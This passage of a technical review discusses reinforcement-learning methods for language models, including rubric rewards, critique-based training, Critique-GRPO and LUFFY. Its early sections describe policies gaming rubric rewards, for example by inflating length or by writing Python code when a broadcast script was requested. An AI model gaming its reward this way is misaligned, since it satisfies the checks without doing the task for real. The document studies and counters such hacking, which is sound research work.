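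Better judging also takes more computation, which is one reason developers use weak judges. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simple classifier to predict GPT-4o's verdicts from the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. On science criteria, its macro-F1 was 0.835, compared with 0.443 when the same small model wrote its verdicts as text. A policy trained with the classifier raised its rubric score from 0.232 to 0.643. With an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote verdicts, the policy reached 0.594 and judging took 10.7 times as long. But the classifier learns GPT-4o's mistakes along with its correct verdicts. People who audited 100 answers to general prompts agreed with GPT-4o on 90.9% of criteria by weight.

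### Can better rubrics prevent it?

The simplest correction for a rubric that ignores length is a separate penalty for long answers. Liu, Harrington and colleagues trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues. The share of answers with at least 4,000 characters rose from 4% before training to 97% after. When they trained with GPT-4o-mini and added a length penalty, the average answer shrank from 3,869 to 1,815 characters and the HealthBench score rose from 29.6% to 31.4%. The penalty makes answers more concise but doesn't check whether the remaining claims are true.

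Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to stop the policy from relying on any one criterion by removing a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, the same ones for every answer in a group. They trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tracked quality with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In science, the score of an 8-billion-parameter policy trained on full rubrics fell 21.5 points from its peak by step 600. Removing half of the criteria reduced the fall to 16.4 points. In medicine, the same change raised the average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1%, but the highest scores were almost the same (31.2% and 31.5%), so stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have worked about as well.

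They also tested POW3R, a method by Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026) that gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers differ. POW3R had slightly outscored the plain weighted sum in the earlier comparison with item response rewards, but here it lowered the late medical score to 27.0%, below the score from ordinary training. Neither method adds requirements that are missing from the rubric.

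*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to find requirements missing from a rubric before training begins. One model tries to write a bad response that meets every criterion. If the response earns full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious defect, another model revises the rubric until the response fails at least one criterion. For example, a response might correctly name Paris as the capital of France but place it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital's name, and the revised one also checks its location.

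After up to seven rounds, the rubrics picked the preferred answer in 77.1% of comparisons, against 74.0% for the best competing method. Policies trained with them did best in 13 of 15 settings. The method directly addresses incomplete rubrics, but it can add a criterion only for an error the attacking model has produced, and the policy may find others during training.

Researchers can update the rubric during training in response to the policy's behavior. According to *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, DR Tulu, a system for writing research reports, adds negative rules as new kinds of reward hacking appear. In *CARE*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) compare the policy's highest-scoring answer to each prompt with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If a judge finds that the policy has exploited a criterion, it rewrites the criterion or adds a rule that reduces the whole reward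 to zero when broken. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast, but the rubric required only "a script", and the policy wrote Python code. If the judge finds no exploitation, it turns the most important difference between the two answers into a sharper criterion.

Li and colleagues tracked how often Gemini 3 Pro preferred the policy's answers to GPT-4.1's. With a fixed rubric, this rate peaked around step 100 and then fell. Adding two general criteria against reward hacking delayed the decline until about step 220. With CARE, the rate reached 47% at step 300 and was still rising. Access to GPT-4.1's answers does not explain the whole gain, because SFT on those answers scored 1.3 on Arena-Hard 2.0, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 10.7 for CARE.

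Of these methods, only CARE is designed to correct for both criteria that the policy exploits and qualities that the rubric omits. It depends on a good reference answer for each prompt. Human reviewers agreed with 99.1% of the judge's decisions about exploitation when the judge could see the reference, but with only 67.1% when it couldn't.

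## What do written critiques add to a numerical reward?

A judge often explains in writing why a solution fell short before grading it, but GRPO uses only the grade. A reward of 0 shows that a solution failed, while a critique can also identify the step that went wrong and suggest a correction. Researchers have trained models to imitate critiques, trained critics to write more useful ones, and used critiques during reinforcement learning to produce better solutions.

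### Critiques as text to imitate

SFT normally trains a model to write a solution to a question x. *Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) instead trains it to write a critique c of an attempted solution y, given both x and y, by maximizing log P(c | x, y). At test time, the model solves problems as usual, without writing a critique.

GPT-4o wrote critiques of 50,000 solutions from the web and judged about 56% of the solutions correct. After training on these critiques, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 57.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 50.4% after SFT on GPT-4o's own solutions. Both methods used GPT-4o, so access to a stronger model doesn't explain the difference. On five benchmarks, the critique-trained model also nearly matched SimpleRL, which was trained with reinforcement learning (50.2% against 50.9%). Its training took 8 GPU-hours, compared with 1,152 for SimpleRL,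 but the 8 hours don't include GPT-4o's work. The team also chose which saved version of the critique-trained model to report by its score on MATH-500, one of the five benchmarks.

*Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Nie et al., 2025) trained the same base model on 600 critiques of different solutions to one problem. The model then averaged 42.2%, compared with 40.2% after reinforcement learning on one problem, and training took 5 GPU-hours instead of more than 120. The paper reported 27.3% for the untrained model, but a more careful evaluation by another team had put it at 32.2%. With that baseline, the gain from critique training is 10.0 points rather than 14.9. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so the training probably brought out abilities that the model already had.

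Critique Fine-Tuning did much worse in a comparison by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*. With 4,000 training problems, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on eight benchmarks from 32.0% to 34.8%, while GRPO reached 41.2%. They used a base model that doesn't specialize in mathematics and less data than the original study, and either difference could explain the weaker result.

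### Training a critic for the revisions it produces

A critique can sound perceptive without helping anyone fix the answer. Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, therefore rewarded critics for the revisions that followed. The critic wrote four critiques of each answer, and the model that had written the answer produced five revisions from each critique. A judge then compared every revision with the original answer. A critique's reward, its *critique utility*, is

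CU = (revisions better than the original + half of the ties) / (number of revisions)

If three revisions are better, one ties and one is worse, the critique earns (3 + 0.5)/5 = 0.7.

With LLaMA-2-7B-Chat as the critic, average utility on new prompts rose from 70.8% before training to 81.1% after. Training the same critic on a judge's preferences between critiques yielded only 72.3%. The pattern held for all five critics tested. The two methods also used different loss functions, but the result suggests that a judge's opinion of a critique is a poor guide to its usefulness.

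A second attempt can also succeed by luck. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026), which trains critics alongside the agents they advise, compares eight second attempts guided by a critique with eight made without one. The guided attempts improved the reward more on both datasets and at every stage of training.

Even a very good critic improves only the answers it critiques. For the model to do better without a critic, its parameters have to change.

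### Critique-GRPO step by step

Zhang and colleagues developed Critique-GRPO for this purpose. For each problem, training works as follows:

1. The policy writes seven solutions. A verifier or judge gives each one a reward of 1 or 0, and a critic writes a critique of it. The critic in the main experiments was GPT-4o.
2. If at least one solution is correct, the problem needs no revisions. If all seven are wrong, the policy receives each failed solution with its critique and writes a revision.
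3. The training code scores the seven revisions and keeps one. It picks a correct one if there is any, and otherwise picks at random.
4. The policy trains on the seven original solutions and the one revision as a single group of eight.

The advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, as in Dr. GRPO, so seven failures alone would give no gradient. Adding one correct revision raises the mean to 1/8, which gives the revision an advantage of +0.875 and each failure −0.125. The objective also averages over originals and revisions separately, so the revision has seven times the weight of all the failures together.

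If the revision is also wrong, all eight rewards are 0, so the advantages are 0 too. Zhang and colleagues describe the method as penalizing incorrect revisions, but it can't do so with these settings.

### Why the revision is off-policy

Although the policy writes the revision, the revision is off-policy data because the policy writes it with the failed solution and the critique in its prompt. The update raises the revision's probability given the problem alone, which is all the model will have at test time.

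Suppose the critique recommends a formula that the policy would rarely generate. The formula's first token might have a probability of 0.6 with the critique in the prompt and 0.01 without it. The importance ratio is then 0.01/0.6 ≈ 0.017, so a standard update would give almost no weight to the token that is most important for the policy to learn. Critique-GRPO therefore uses *policy shaping*, a technique from Yan and colleagues that gives more of the learning signal to tokens with low probability under the policy.

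Revisions can also destabilize training because they differ so much from what the policy would normally write. Zhang and colleagues tried using between one and seven original solutions per revision. With fewer originals per revision, entropy jumped late in training and accuracy fell.

### How far can a critique narrow the search?

Zhang and colleagues offer a theoretical argument for critiques. Suppose a solution has five steps with ten options at each, and only one of the 10⁵ = 100,000 possible sequences is correct. A reward of 0 rules out only the sequence just tried, so the search could take up to 100,000 attempts.

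If a critique locates the first wrong step, the solver can keep the earlier steps, which must be right, and try another option at the wrong one. Each step takes at most ten tries, so five steps take at most about 5 × 10 = 50. If the critique also supplies the correct step, six attempts are always enough. In general, with S options at each of L steps, locating the first error reduces the search from about S^L attempts to about S × L, and also supplying the correction reduces it to about L.

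The argument assumes that the critique correctly locates the first error. If the critique marks a correct step as wrong, the solver discards the right option and may never find the solution. When Zhang and colleagues reversed the critiques' verdicts during training, entropy rose sharply and performance fell.

The practical benefit of critiques is also smaller than this comparison suggests. The comparison assumes a solver that tries options blindly, whereas a trained policy already favors sensible steps. It also includes a new critique after every failed attempt, but Critique-GRPO revises each failed solution only once.

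### Which failures can a critique fix?

To measure the benefit of critiques directly, Zhang and colleagues took models already trained with GRPO and found the training questions each model still got wrong in all four attempts. They asked the models to revise these answers with three kinds of feedback: a statement that the solution was incorrect, that statement plus the correct final answer, and a step-by-step critique by GPT-4o.

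| Policy after GRPO | Questions with four failures | Fixed with "incorrect" | Fixed with "incorrect" and the answer | Fixed with a step-by-step critique |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.07% | 7.05% | 6.88% | 55.37% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 17.18% | 11.21% | 12.23% | 66.96% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.75% | 8.67% | 10.67% | 20.00% |

Given step-by-step critiques, Qwen2.5-7B produced a correct revision for 55.37% of the questions it had persistently failed, compared with about 7% when it was told only that its answer was incorrect. The 7% roughly estimates how often another attempt succeeds without real guidance, so luck explains little of the difference. Critiques led to the higher rate even though GPT-4o produced a usable one for only 60% of the failed solutions.

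Giving the model the right answer made almost no difference, so the useful information must have been in the critique's reasoning. But a critique might provide that reasoning without diagnosing any error. In the example Zhang and colleagues print, GPT-4o recommends a specific formula, outlines the correct approach and states the final answer, 7/25. This is close to an expert solution, although they stress that their critiques contain none.

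Other results suggest that the method doesn't depend on a stronger model's knowledge. When Qwen3-8B trained on critiques of its own solutions, it averaged 68.13% on the eight benchmarks, almost the same as with GPT-4o's critiques (68.26%). It also had a higher pass@k than GRPO on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k from 1 to 256. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, a specialized critic with 7 billion parameters gave 47.98%, compared with 47.08% for GPT-4o. Increasing the average critique length from 683 to 2,079 tokens lowered the score to 46.00%.

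### How much does accuracy improve?

The Critique-GRPO abstract reports gains of 15.0 to 21.6 points over the untrained Qwen models. Where there is a direct comparison, ordinary reinforcement learning accounts for most of the gain. Dr. GRPO raised Qwen2.5-7B from 32.04% to 42.66%, and Critique-GRPO reached 47.08%, so critiques and the changes that came with them added 4.4 points. On Qwen3-8B, they added 3.8 points, from 64.46% to 68.26%. The 21.6-point gain is on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where Zhang and colleagues compared their method only with other teams' published results.

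An ablation on Qwen2.5-7B separates the changes:

| Training | Average on eight benchmarks | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GRPO | 41.18% | |
| Without the KL penalty | 42.66% | +1.5 |
| Plus one random revision | 43.26% | +0.6 |
| Plus a preference for correct revisions | 43.95% | +0.7 |
| Plus policy shaping | 47.08% | +3.1 |

Adding the revisions without policy shaping raised the score by only 1.3 points, so most of the gain over Dr. GRPO came from how the policy learned from them.

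Even the 4.4-point gain comes mostly from a few questions. The improvements over Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B add up to about 35 points across the eight benchmarks, and about 29 of these come from AMC23 and AIME24. Those two tests have 70 questions in total, and the gain on them amounts to 11 more correct answers. AMC23 also accounts for 17.5 of the 25 points behind the average gain from policy shaping.

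The Dr. GRPO run's low score on AMC23 may be due to chance. It scored 40.0% there, against 50.0% for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but did far better on MATH-500 (78.4% against 67.0%).

The individual scores for four models show how much depends on these two tests and on the baseline:

| Policy | Baseline | Gain on all eight | Gain on AMC23 and AIME24 | Gain on the other six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
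| Qwen2.5-7B | Dr. GRPO | 4.4 | 14.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | GRPO | 5.9 | 11.7 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Dr. GRPO | 3.8 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | 4.5 | 11.7 | 2.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | GRPO | 6.0 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | GRPO | 3.9 | 6.3 | 3.1 |

(For Llama, the averages that Zhang and colleagues report imply a gain of 5.1 points, but the individual scores give 6.0.)

The replications on Llama and Qwen3-32B are encouraging because the gains extend to all eight benchmarks, but they use plain GRPO as the baseline. On Qwen2.5-7B, using that baseline makes the gain on the six larger tests look four times as big. Some of the improvement on Llama and Qwen3-32B may therefore come from changes to GRPO that have nothing to do with critiques. I think critiques probably add one or two points on the Qwen models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, but the evidence for four is weak.

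### Re-runs by other teams

Other teams have had mixed results with Critique-GRPO. *R³L* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for a method in which the model diagnoses its failed attempts and tries again. Averaged over six mathematics tests, Critique-GRPO beat GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (30.7% against 23.8%) and about matched it on Qwen3-4B (64.6% against 63.6%). On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it was worse on all six tests, averaging 36.9% against GRPO's 50.0%.

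The two groups probably didn't use the same procedure. Shi and colleagues describe generating as many revisions as original solutions, and report that this ran 1.8 to 2.0 times slower. Zhang and colleagues revise only when every solution fails, and their training took 2% to 6% more GPU time than GRPO. The poor result on the 7-billion-parameter model suggests that revisions can do harm, but it doesn't refute the original finding.

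The prompt format may also matter. *MulFeRL* (2026) reports that Critique-GRPO's scores fell when it used the same prompts and strict answer template as a competing method. GRPO's scores also fell slightly under these conditions.

### Hints from a reference solution

Many training problems come with a worked solution, which can guide a revision without a critic. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (RGPO; Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) reveals that solution to the policy in stages. It gives no hints during the first pass through the data. If the policy fails every attempt at a problem, the next pass reveals one more part of the solution. If any attempt succeeds, the next pass hides one part again.

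The policy always makes some attempts without the hint, and GRPO trains it on these as usual. The training code keeps a guided solution only if it earns a higher reward than every unguided attempt. It then uses SFT to train the policy to produce that solution from the problem alone, so that the policy doesn't depend on hints.

Guided attempts are worthwhile whenever they succeed more often than unguided ones. Suppose the policy solves a problem 1% of the time alone and 20% of the time with a hint. Eight unguided attempts then have about an 8% chance of including at least one success. Replacing four of them with guided attempts raises that chance to 1 − 0.99⁴ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 61%.

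RGPO averaged 26.8% on four mathematics benchmarks with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 19.7% for GRPO and 21.8% for HINT, the best of the other methods that use outside guidance. HINT is the fairer comparison because GRPO had no access to the worked solutions.

A simulation shows why the filter and the gradual hints matter. Phan and colleagues made the reference solutions wrong about three of eight difficult types of decision. GRPO solved none of the hard test problems, training directly on the references solved 12.8%, and RGPO solved 99.5%, although it accepted only about seven guided solutions per run. Without the filter, RGPO did no better than direct imitation. When the policy always saw the whole solution, it learned to copy the answer and fell to chance once the hint was removed. In experiments with real models, full hints also led to very short answers that earned high rewards in training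 but did worse without the hint.

### Guidance from missed rubric criteria

Written feedback can also help where there is no single right answer. *Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GOLF, a method that uses feedback on a whole group of answers. GOLF was 2.3 times as sample-efficient as a GRPO baseline on WildBench and 2.1 times as sample-efficient on Arena-Hard. Both used the same reward model, so the gain did not come from a better one.

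A rubric already contains much of the information in a written critique. *RISE-RL* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the verdicts on individual criteria, which a weighted sum discards. It scores each criterion by multiplying its weight by the number of answers in the group that miss it. A criterion with a weight of 3 that all eight answers miss scores 24, while one with a weight of 5 that two answers miss scores 10. The training code adds the highest-scoring criteria to the prompt, and the policy writes a second group of answers from the expanded prompt.

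The code keeps only guided answers whose reward on the full rubric exceeds the ordinary answers' average. The policy learns from them through a separate loss, which uses the original prompt and gives more weight to unlikely tokens. Once the guided answers stop improving relative to the ordinary ones, the guidance ends and training continues with GRPO alone.

The separate loss is an important difference from Critique-GRPO, which puts revisions and original solutions in one group. Suppose unguided answers average 0.5 and an equal number of guided answers average 0.9. The mean of a shared group is 0.7, so an unguided answer with a reward of 0.6 gets a negative advantage even though it is above the unguided average. When Hou and colleagues tried a shared group, scores were lower on all four benchmarks they checked.

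Compared with ordinary rubric training, RISE-RL raised the average score on eight benchmarks by 1.3 points for Qwen3-4B and by 3.3 points for Qwen3-14B, from 67.2% to 70.5%. On science questions, Qwen3-4B averaged 63.1% with the criteria RISE-RL selected, 60.5% with the five most heavily weighted criteria, and 59.5% with five random ones. RISE-RL's second group of answers takes extra computation, but on writing tasks the method still led by 1.2 points when ordinary rubric training ran for about the same time.

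Showing the policy which criteria it misses could also make it better at exploiting the rubric, so the best evidence of real improvement comes from tests with answer keys. On the 14-billion-parameter model, RISE-RL scored 81.6% on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, compared with 78.2% for ordinary rubric training. On GPQA-Diamond, RISE-RL scored 59.6% and ordinary rubric training scored 56.0%.

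## How can another model's solutions be added to GRPO training?

RGPO gave the policy worked solutions as hints and trained it on the responses it then generated. A more direct method adds a stronger model's solution to the GRPO group and treats it like another rollout. This is a *hybrid method*, one that uses off-policy trajectories within on-policy reinforcement learning. The best-known example is LUFFY ("Learning to reason Under oFF-policY guidance"), by Yan and colleagues.

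The training set contains about 45,000 problems from OpenR1-Math-220k, a public dataset with solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It includes only solutions that passed the verifier and had at most 8,192 tokens. For each problem, the policy writes seven rollouts, and the training code adds DeepSeek-R1's stored solution as the eighth member of the group.

### How much does the expert solution count?

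LUFFY follows Dr. GRPO and does not divide by the standard deviation. The expert solution always earns a reward of 1. If k of the seven rollouts are correct, the group's mean is (k + 1)/8, and the expert's advantage is

1 − (k + 1)/8 = (7 − k)/8

| Correct rollouts | Group mean | Advantage of the expert and of each correct rollout | Advantage of each wrong rollout |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 of 7 | 0.125 | +0.875 | −0.125 |
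| 3 of 7 | 0.500 | +0.500 | −0.500 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | −0.875 |
| 7 of 7 | 1.000 | 0 | |

The expert solution therefore matters most when every rollout from the policy fails, a case where ordinary GRPO gets no gradient. The expert solution's advantage shrinks as the policy improves and reaches zero once all seven rollouts are correct. Yan and colleagues describe this as an automatic shift from imitation to exploration. A correct rollout never gets a larger advantage than the expert solution, but correct rollouts outnumber it as the policy improves.

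The other model's solutions have to be in the same group as solutions from the model being trained. A single expert solution in a group of its own would have an advantage of zero, because its reward would equal the group's mean.

### The missing probability

For the policy's own rollouts, LUFFY uses the usual importance ratio rᵢₜ. For an expert token, the ratio should be the token's probability under the policy divided by its probability under DeepSeek-R1. With qₜ for that ratio and A_E for the expert's advantage, the mixed objective is

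J = (1/Z) { Σₜ qₜ A_E + Σᵢ Σₜ min[ rᵢₜ Aᵢ , clip(rᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ ] }

where Z is a normalizing constant. The first sum covers the expert's tokens and the second covers the policy's.

Public datasets contain DeepSeek-R1's text but not the probability it assigned to each token. The policy and DeepSeek-R1 may also split the same text into different tokens, which makes the probabilities hard to recover. Yan and colleagues therefore set DeepSeek-R1's probability to 1 for every token, so qₜ equals the policy's probability, p.

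The method also removes clipping from the expert's tokens. This makes no difference, because clipping would never have applied to them. The expert's advantage is never negative, so only the upper limit could matter, and the ratio can't exceed 1, which is below that limit.

The shortcut gives little weight to the tokens that the policy most needs to learn, which are those it currently assigns a low probability. The model computes a token's probability p from a raw score called a *logit*, and raising the logit of the expert's token increases p at the rate p(1 − p). This rate is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.01, so the training signal for the unlikely token is about one twenty-fifth as strong.

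Training then mostly reinforces expert tokens that are already fairly likely under the policy, which concentrates its probabilities further. In experiments by Yan and colleagues, entropy collapsed much faster than in on-policy training. The model improved quickly at first but soon stalled, and it ended slightly below the on-policy model.

### Policy shaping

LUFFY corrects this by replacing qₜ in the objective with f(qₜ), where

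f(x) = x/(x + γ), with γ = 0.1

The slope of this function is f′(x) = 0.1/(x + 0.1)². The logit's gradient factor becomes f′(p) × p(1 − p), and at p = 0.01 the calculation is

0.1/0.11² × 0.0099 ≈ 8.26 × 0.0099 ≈ 0.082

At p = 0.5, it is 0.1/0.6² × 0.25 ≈ 0.069. Shaping therefore raises the first factor about eightfold and cuts the second to little more than a quarter. SFT, which increases log p directly, has a factor of 1 − p:

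| Policy's probability for the expert's token | Without shaping | With shaping | SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.999 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.082 | 0.990 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | 0.225 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.069 | 0.500 |
| 0.9 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.100 |

LUFFY also multiplies its factors by the expert's advantage. Shaping strengthens the update for tokens with a probability below about 0.22 and weakens it for the rest. The update is largest for tokens with a probability of about 0.08, compared with 0.5 without shaping. Shaping strengthens an update at most tenfold, so a token with a probability of 0.001 still changes very little. LUFFY therefore pushes hardest on tokens the policy would occasionally write, whereas SFT pushes hardest on those it would almost never write.

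Yan and colleagues tested each part of the method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training | Average on six mathematics benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| On-policy | 45.5 |
| On-policy, with shaping | 42.0 |
| On-policy, without clipping | 44.9 |
| Expert solutions, without shaping | 44.4 |
| Expert solutions, with shaping | 47.8 |
| Expert solutions, with shaping and without clipping | 50.1 |

Adding expert solutions alone lowered the score by 1.1 points, and shaping then raised it by 3.4. The run in the last row also removes clipping from the policy's own rollouts, although the paper's formula retains it. Yan and colleagues made this change because clipping occurred more often in LUFFY than in on-policy training and could hold back learning from unfamiliar solutions. Removing clipping accounts for half of LUFFY's 4.6-point lead over on-policy training.

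The lower score of the on-policy run with shaping is weak evidence about whether emphasizing unlikely tokens would help without an expert. The ratio for a policy's own tokens is close to 1, whether or not the tokens are likely. If the researchers applied the shaping function to that ratio, it would have multiplied nearly every token's gradient by about 0.08 and would not have favored unlikely tokens.

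Yan and colleagues tried five values of γ from 0.05 to 0.5, and the score fell notably on either side of 0.1. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026), which uses LUFFY as a baseline, also chose 0.1 after trying 0.01, 0.1 and 0.2.

### What the model learns from the expert

Early in LUFFY's training, the policy's solutions grew longer, approaching the length of DeepSeek-R1's. Its reward fell below the on-policy run's during this period but later overtook it. Its entropy stayed higher than the on-policy run's throughout and sometimes rose, for example between steps 200 and 250.

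Yan and colleagues argue that LUFFY imitates more selectively than SFT, which copies rigidly. They compared each model's solutions with DeepSeek-R1's on 1,000 held-out problems using BLEU, which measures overlap in wording. LUFFY scored 44.8, much closer to SFT's 57.5 than to on-policy training's 8.8. But LUFFY did not reproduce all of the SFT model's behavior. Its benchmark solutions averaged 2,832 tokens, compared with 4,646 for the SFT model.

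The difference was clearer with more random sampling. When sampling was nearly deterministic, SFT and LUFFY had similar pass@8 on AIME 2024 and AMC combined. As randomness increased, LUFFY's pass@8 rose while SFT's fell. LUFFY could evidently find correct solutions among its less probable outputs, which is useful for further reinforcement learning.

### When the policy is too weak to start alone

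On-policy training of Llama-3.1-8B collapsed on the harder of two datasets, but with LUFFY the training reward rose steadily on both. The easier dataset contained 7,300 problems that DeepSeek-R1 had solved in at most 2,000 tokens. The harder one raised the limit to 4,000 tokens and contained 25,400 problems, including easy ones.

This is good evidence that expert solutions can get training started, but the benchmark scores come only from models trained on the easier set. LUFFY averaged 13.2, compared with 9.6 for on-policy training and 5.9 for SFT. More than two thirds of its lead over on-policy training came from MATH-500, where accuracy rose from 23.4% to 39.0%. Its score on Minerva was 2.5 points lower, and it solved almost none of the AIME problems. The LUFFY model was still weak, averaging less than Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama, which scored 17.1.

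Xia, Yang and colleagues report the opposite outcome on a hard subset of OpenR1-Math in *RePO* (2026). In their LUFFY run, entropy became unstable, gradients exploded and the reward vanished. They attribute this to a mismatch between the two models' vocabularies. This is doubtful because the policy's tokenizer can encode ordinary text from any source exactly. Tokens that are very unlikely under the policy seem a more plausible cause. Whatever the cause, training on expert solutions can be unstable.

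### Is this really importance sampling?

Importance sampling estimates how one policy would perform using samples from another. It gives more weight to samples that the first policy would produce more often than the second, and less weight to the others. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that this requires knowing or estimating the probabilities of the policy that produced the samples. *Vision-EKIPL* (2025), which adds outside solutions to training on images, likewise derives that an unbiased estimate must divide by the outside source's probability.

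LUFFY's shortcut does not meet this requirement. Suppose the policy and DeepSeek-R1 both give a token a probability of 0.1. The correct ratio is 1, but LUFFY uses 0.1 because it treats DeepSeek-R1's probability as 1. Since no probability exceeds 1, this can make the ratio too small but never too large, and shaping then changes it again. Even DeepSeek-R1's true probabilities would not be exactly right, because Yan and colleagues had discarded its wrong and very long solutions.

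*Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that when the assumed probabilities are wrong, its upper bound on the bias grows exponentially with the number of steps. This bound applies to a method that multiplies the ratios of all the steps together. LUFFY weights each token separately, so the errors don't compound in the same way, but its expert term is still best understood as weighted imitation.

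Yan and colleagues prove that over K updates, the smallest expected squared gradient falls at least as fast as a constant divided by √K. Training therefore approaches a *stationary point*, where the gradient is zero. This does not guarantee a good policy, because the gradient is also zero in an on-policy run whose rollouts all fail.

The theorem also assumes that clipping keeps the ratios between two positive limits, but LUFFY doesn't clip the expert's ratios. The theorem's constant grows with √(upper limit / lower limit). If the ratios range from 0.0001 to 1, this square root is 100, and it grows without bound as the smallest ratio approaches zero. The proof also moves each sample's weight outside an average over samples, which is invalid because LUFFY's weights depend on the sample.

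Yan and colleagues also argue informally that shaping reduces the variance of the weights. They assume that the ratio averages 1, but under the shortcut this is true only if the policy assigns probability 1 to every expert token. The support for LUFFY therefore comes from its experiments.

### Off-policy learning as pessimism

A method may work well without exact importance ratios. Sakhi, Arzhantsev and colleagues offer an explanation in *Off-Policy Learning to Reason Works Because It Is More Pessimistic Than You Think* (2026). They study methods that use advantages to change the probabilities of older solutions, with a penalty for moving too far from the policy that wrote them. For each solution, the objective is

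A log π − (β/2) (log(π/π_old))²

where π is the solution's probability under the new policy, π_old is its probability under the older one, and β is the strength of the penalty. If ρ is the ratio π/π_old at a stationary point, then

log ρ + τρ = A/β

The number τ takes whatever value makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If τ is zero, ρ grows exponentially with the advantage, and if τ is positive, it grows much more slowly. For A/β = 5, a solution becomes about 148 times as likely when τ = 0 but only 3.7 times as likely when τ = 1. Sakhi and colleagues call this pessimism because it keeps the policy from putting too much probability on a few solutions that happened to score well.

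The sign of τ depends on the average advantage. In ordinary policy-gradient training, adding the same constant to every advantage does not change the expected update, but here it changes the policy that training aims for. Sakhi and colleagues therefore set the advantage to the reward minus the group's mean, plus β, which ensures that τ is at least 1. They tested this on Qwen3-8B with solutions from versions of the model that were 32 to 256 updates old. Training remained stable, while OAPL, an existing method without importance ratios, collapsed or became unstable when β was small or the samples were very old.

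This result does not justify LUFFY's shortcut. The study's samples came from earlier versions of the same model, so their original probabilities were available for the penalty. LUFFY has no such penalty, and DeepSeek-R1's solutions may have had almost zero probability under the policy. LUFFY's unshaped ratio is loosely conservative because it is never larger than the correct one, but this conservatism prevented the policy from learning unfamiliar tokens.

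### Rewriting the expert solution

Researchers can make the expert solution more like the policy's own writing instead of adjusting the ratio. *Reason in the Words You Speak* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that answer questions about videos. Its method, Echo-GRPO, might change "school of fish" to "several fish" if the policy is more likely to use the second phrase.

The initial policy rewrites the expert solution token by token, using two sets of probabilities. For the first set, the policy's prompt contains the expert solution and an instruction to rewrite it, and the code keeps only the five most likely tokens. For the second, the prompt contains only the video and the question. The code multiplies the two probabilities for each remaining token, then rescales the products to sum to 1. This favors tokens that fit the expert's meaning and that the policy would also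 be likely to produce without the expert solution.

Lee and colleagues compared this with a mixed-policy baseline that differs from LUFFY. It divides an expert token's probability by its probability under the policy just before the update, so every ratio starts at 1, and it keeps clipping, which restricts unlikely tokens most. They found that 71.8% of the clipped tokens were important to the meaning, such as nouns from the question. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B with several changes to this baseline:

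| Training | Average on three video benchmarks |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO without expert solutions | 56.0 |
| Expert solutions, with clipping | 35.9 |
| No clipping of any token | 40.8 |
| No clipping of a random subset | 48.4 |
| No clipping of important tokens | 52.0 |
| Expert solutions rewritten by another model | 52.7 |
| Expert solutions rewritten by the policy from a single prompt | 56.9 |
| Echo-GRPO | 58.2 |

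The random and important subsets contained the same number of tokens, so the choice of tokens evidently mattered. But clipping can't be the only problem, because removing it for every token helped less than removing it for a random subset. Only the runs in which the policy rewrote the solutions itself beat ordinary GRPO. Most of the improvement came from the rewriting, and combining the two sets of probabilities added 1.3 points.

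Across the five benchmarks, Echo-GRPO led GRPO by 1.3 points on Qwen3-VL-4B and by 1.8 on InternVL3.5-4B, but the two tied on Qwen3-VL-8B. When Lee and colleagues adapted LUFFY to this task, it averaged 51.9, compared with 55.9 for GRPO. Rewriting the solutions raised LUFFY's score by only 0.3 points. It may have helped LUFFY less because LUFFY does not clip expert tokens.

Xia and colleagues also have the policy rewrite the expert solution, but they use the rewritten solution only when enough rollouts fail, in which case it replaces the rollout with the lowest reward. The rewritten solution is off-policy for the same reason as the revisions in Critique-GRPO, although Xia and colleagues say that their method preserves on-policy training. It is probably less off-policy than the original solution.

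### Four expert examples

LUFFY needs an expert solution for every training problem. Han, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Can David Beat Goliath?*, used only four in total. They trained small models to answer questions that require several searches, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. With few rollouts per question, the models rarely found the necessary documents, and they learned to answer without searching.

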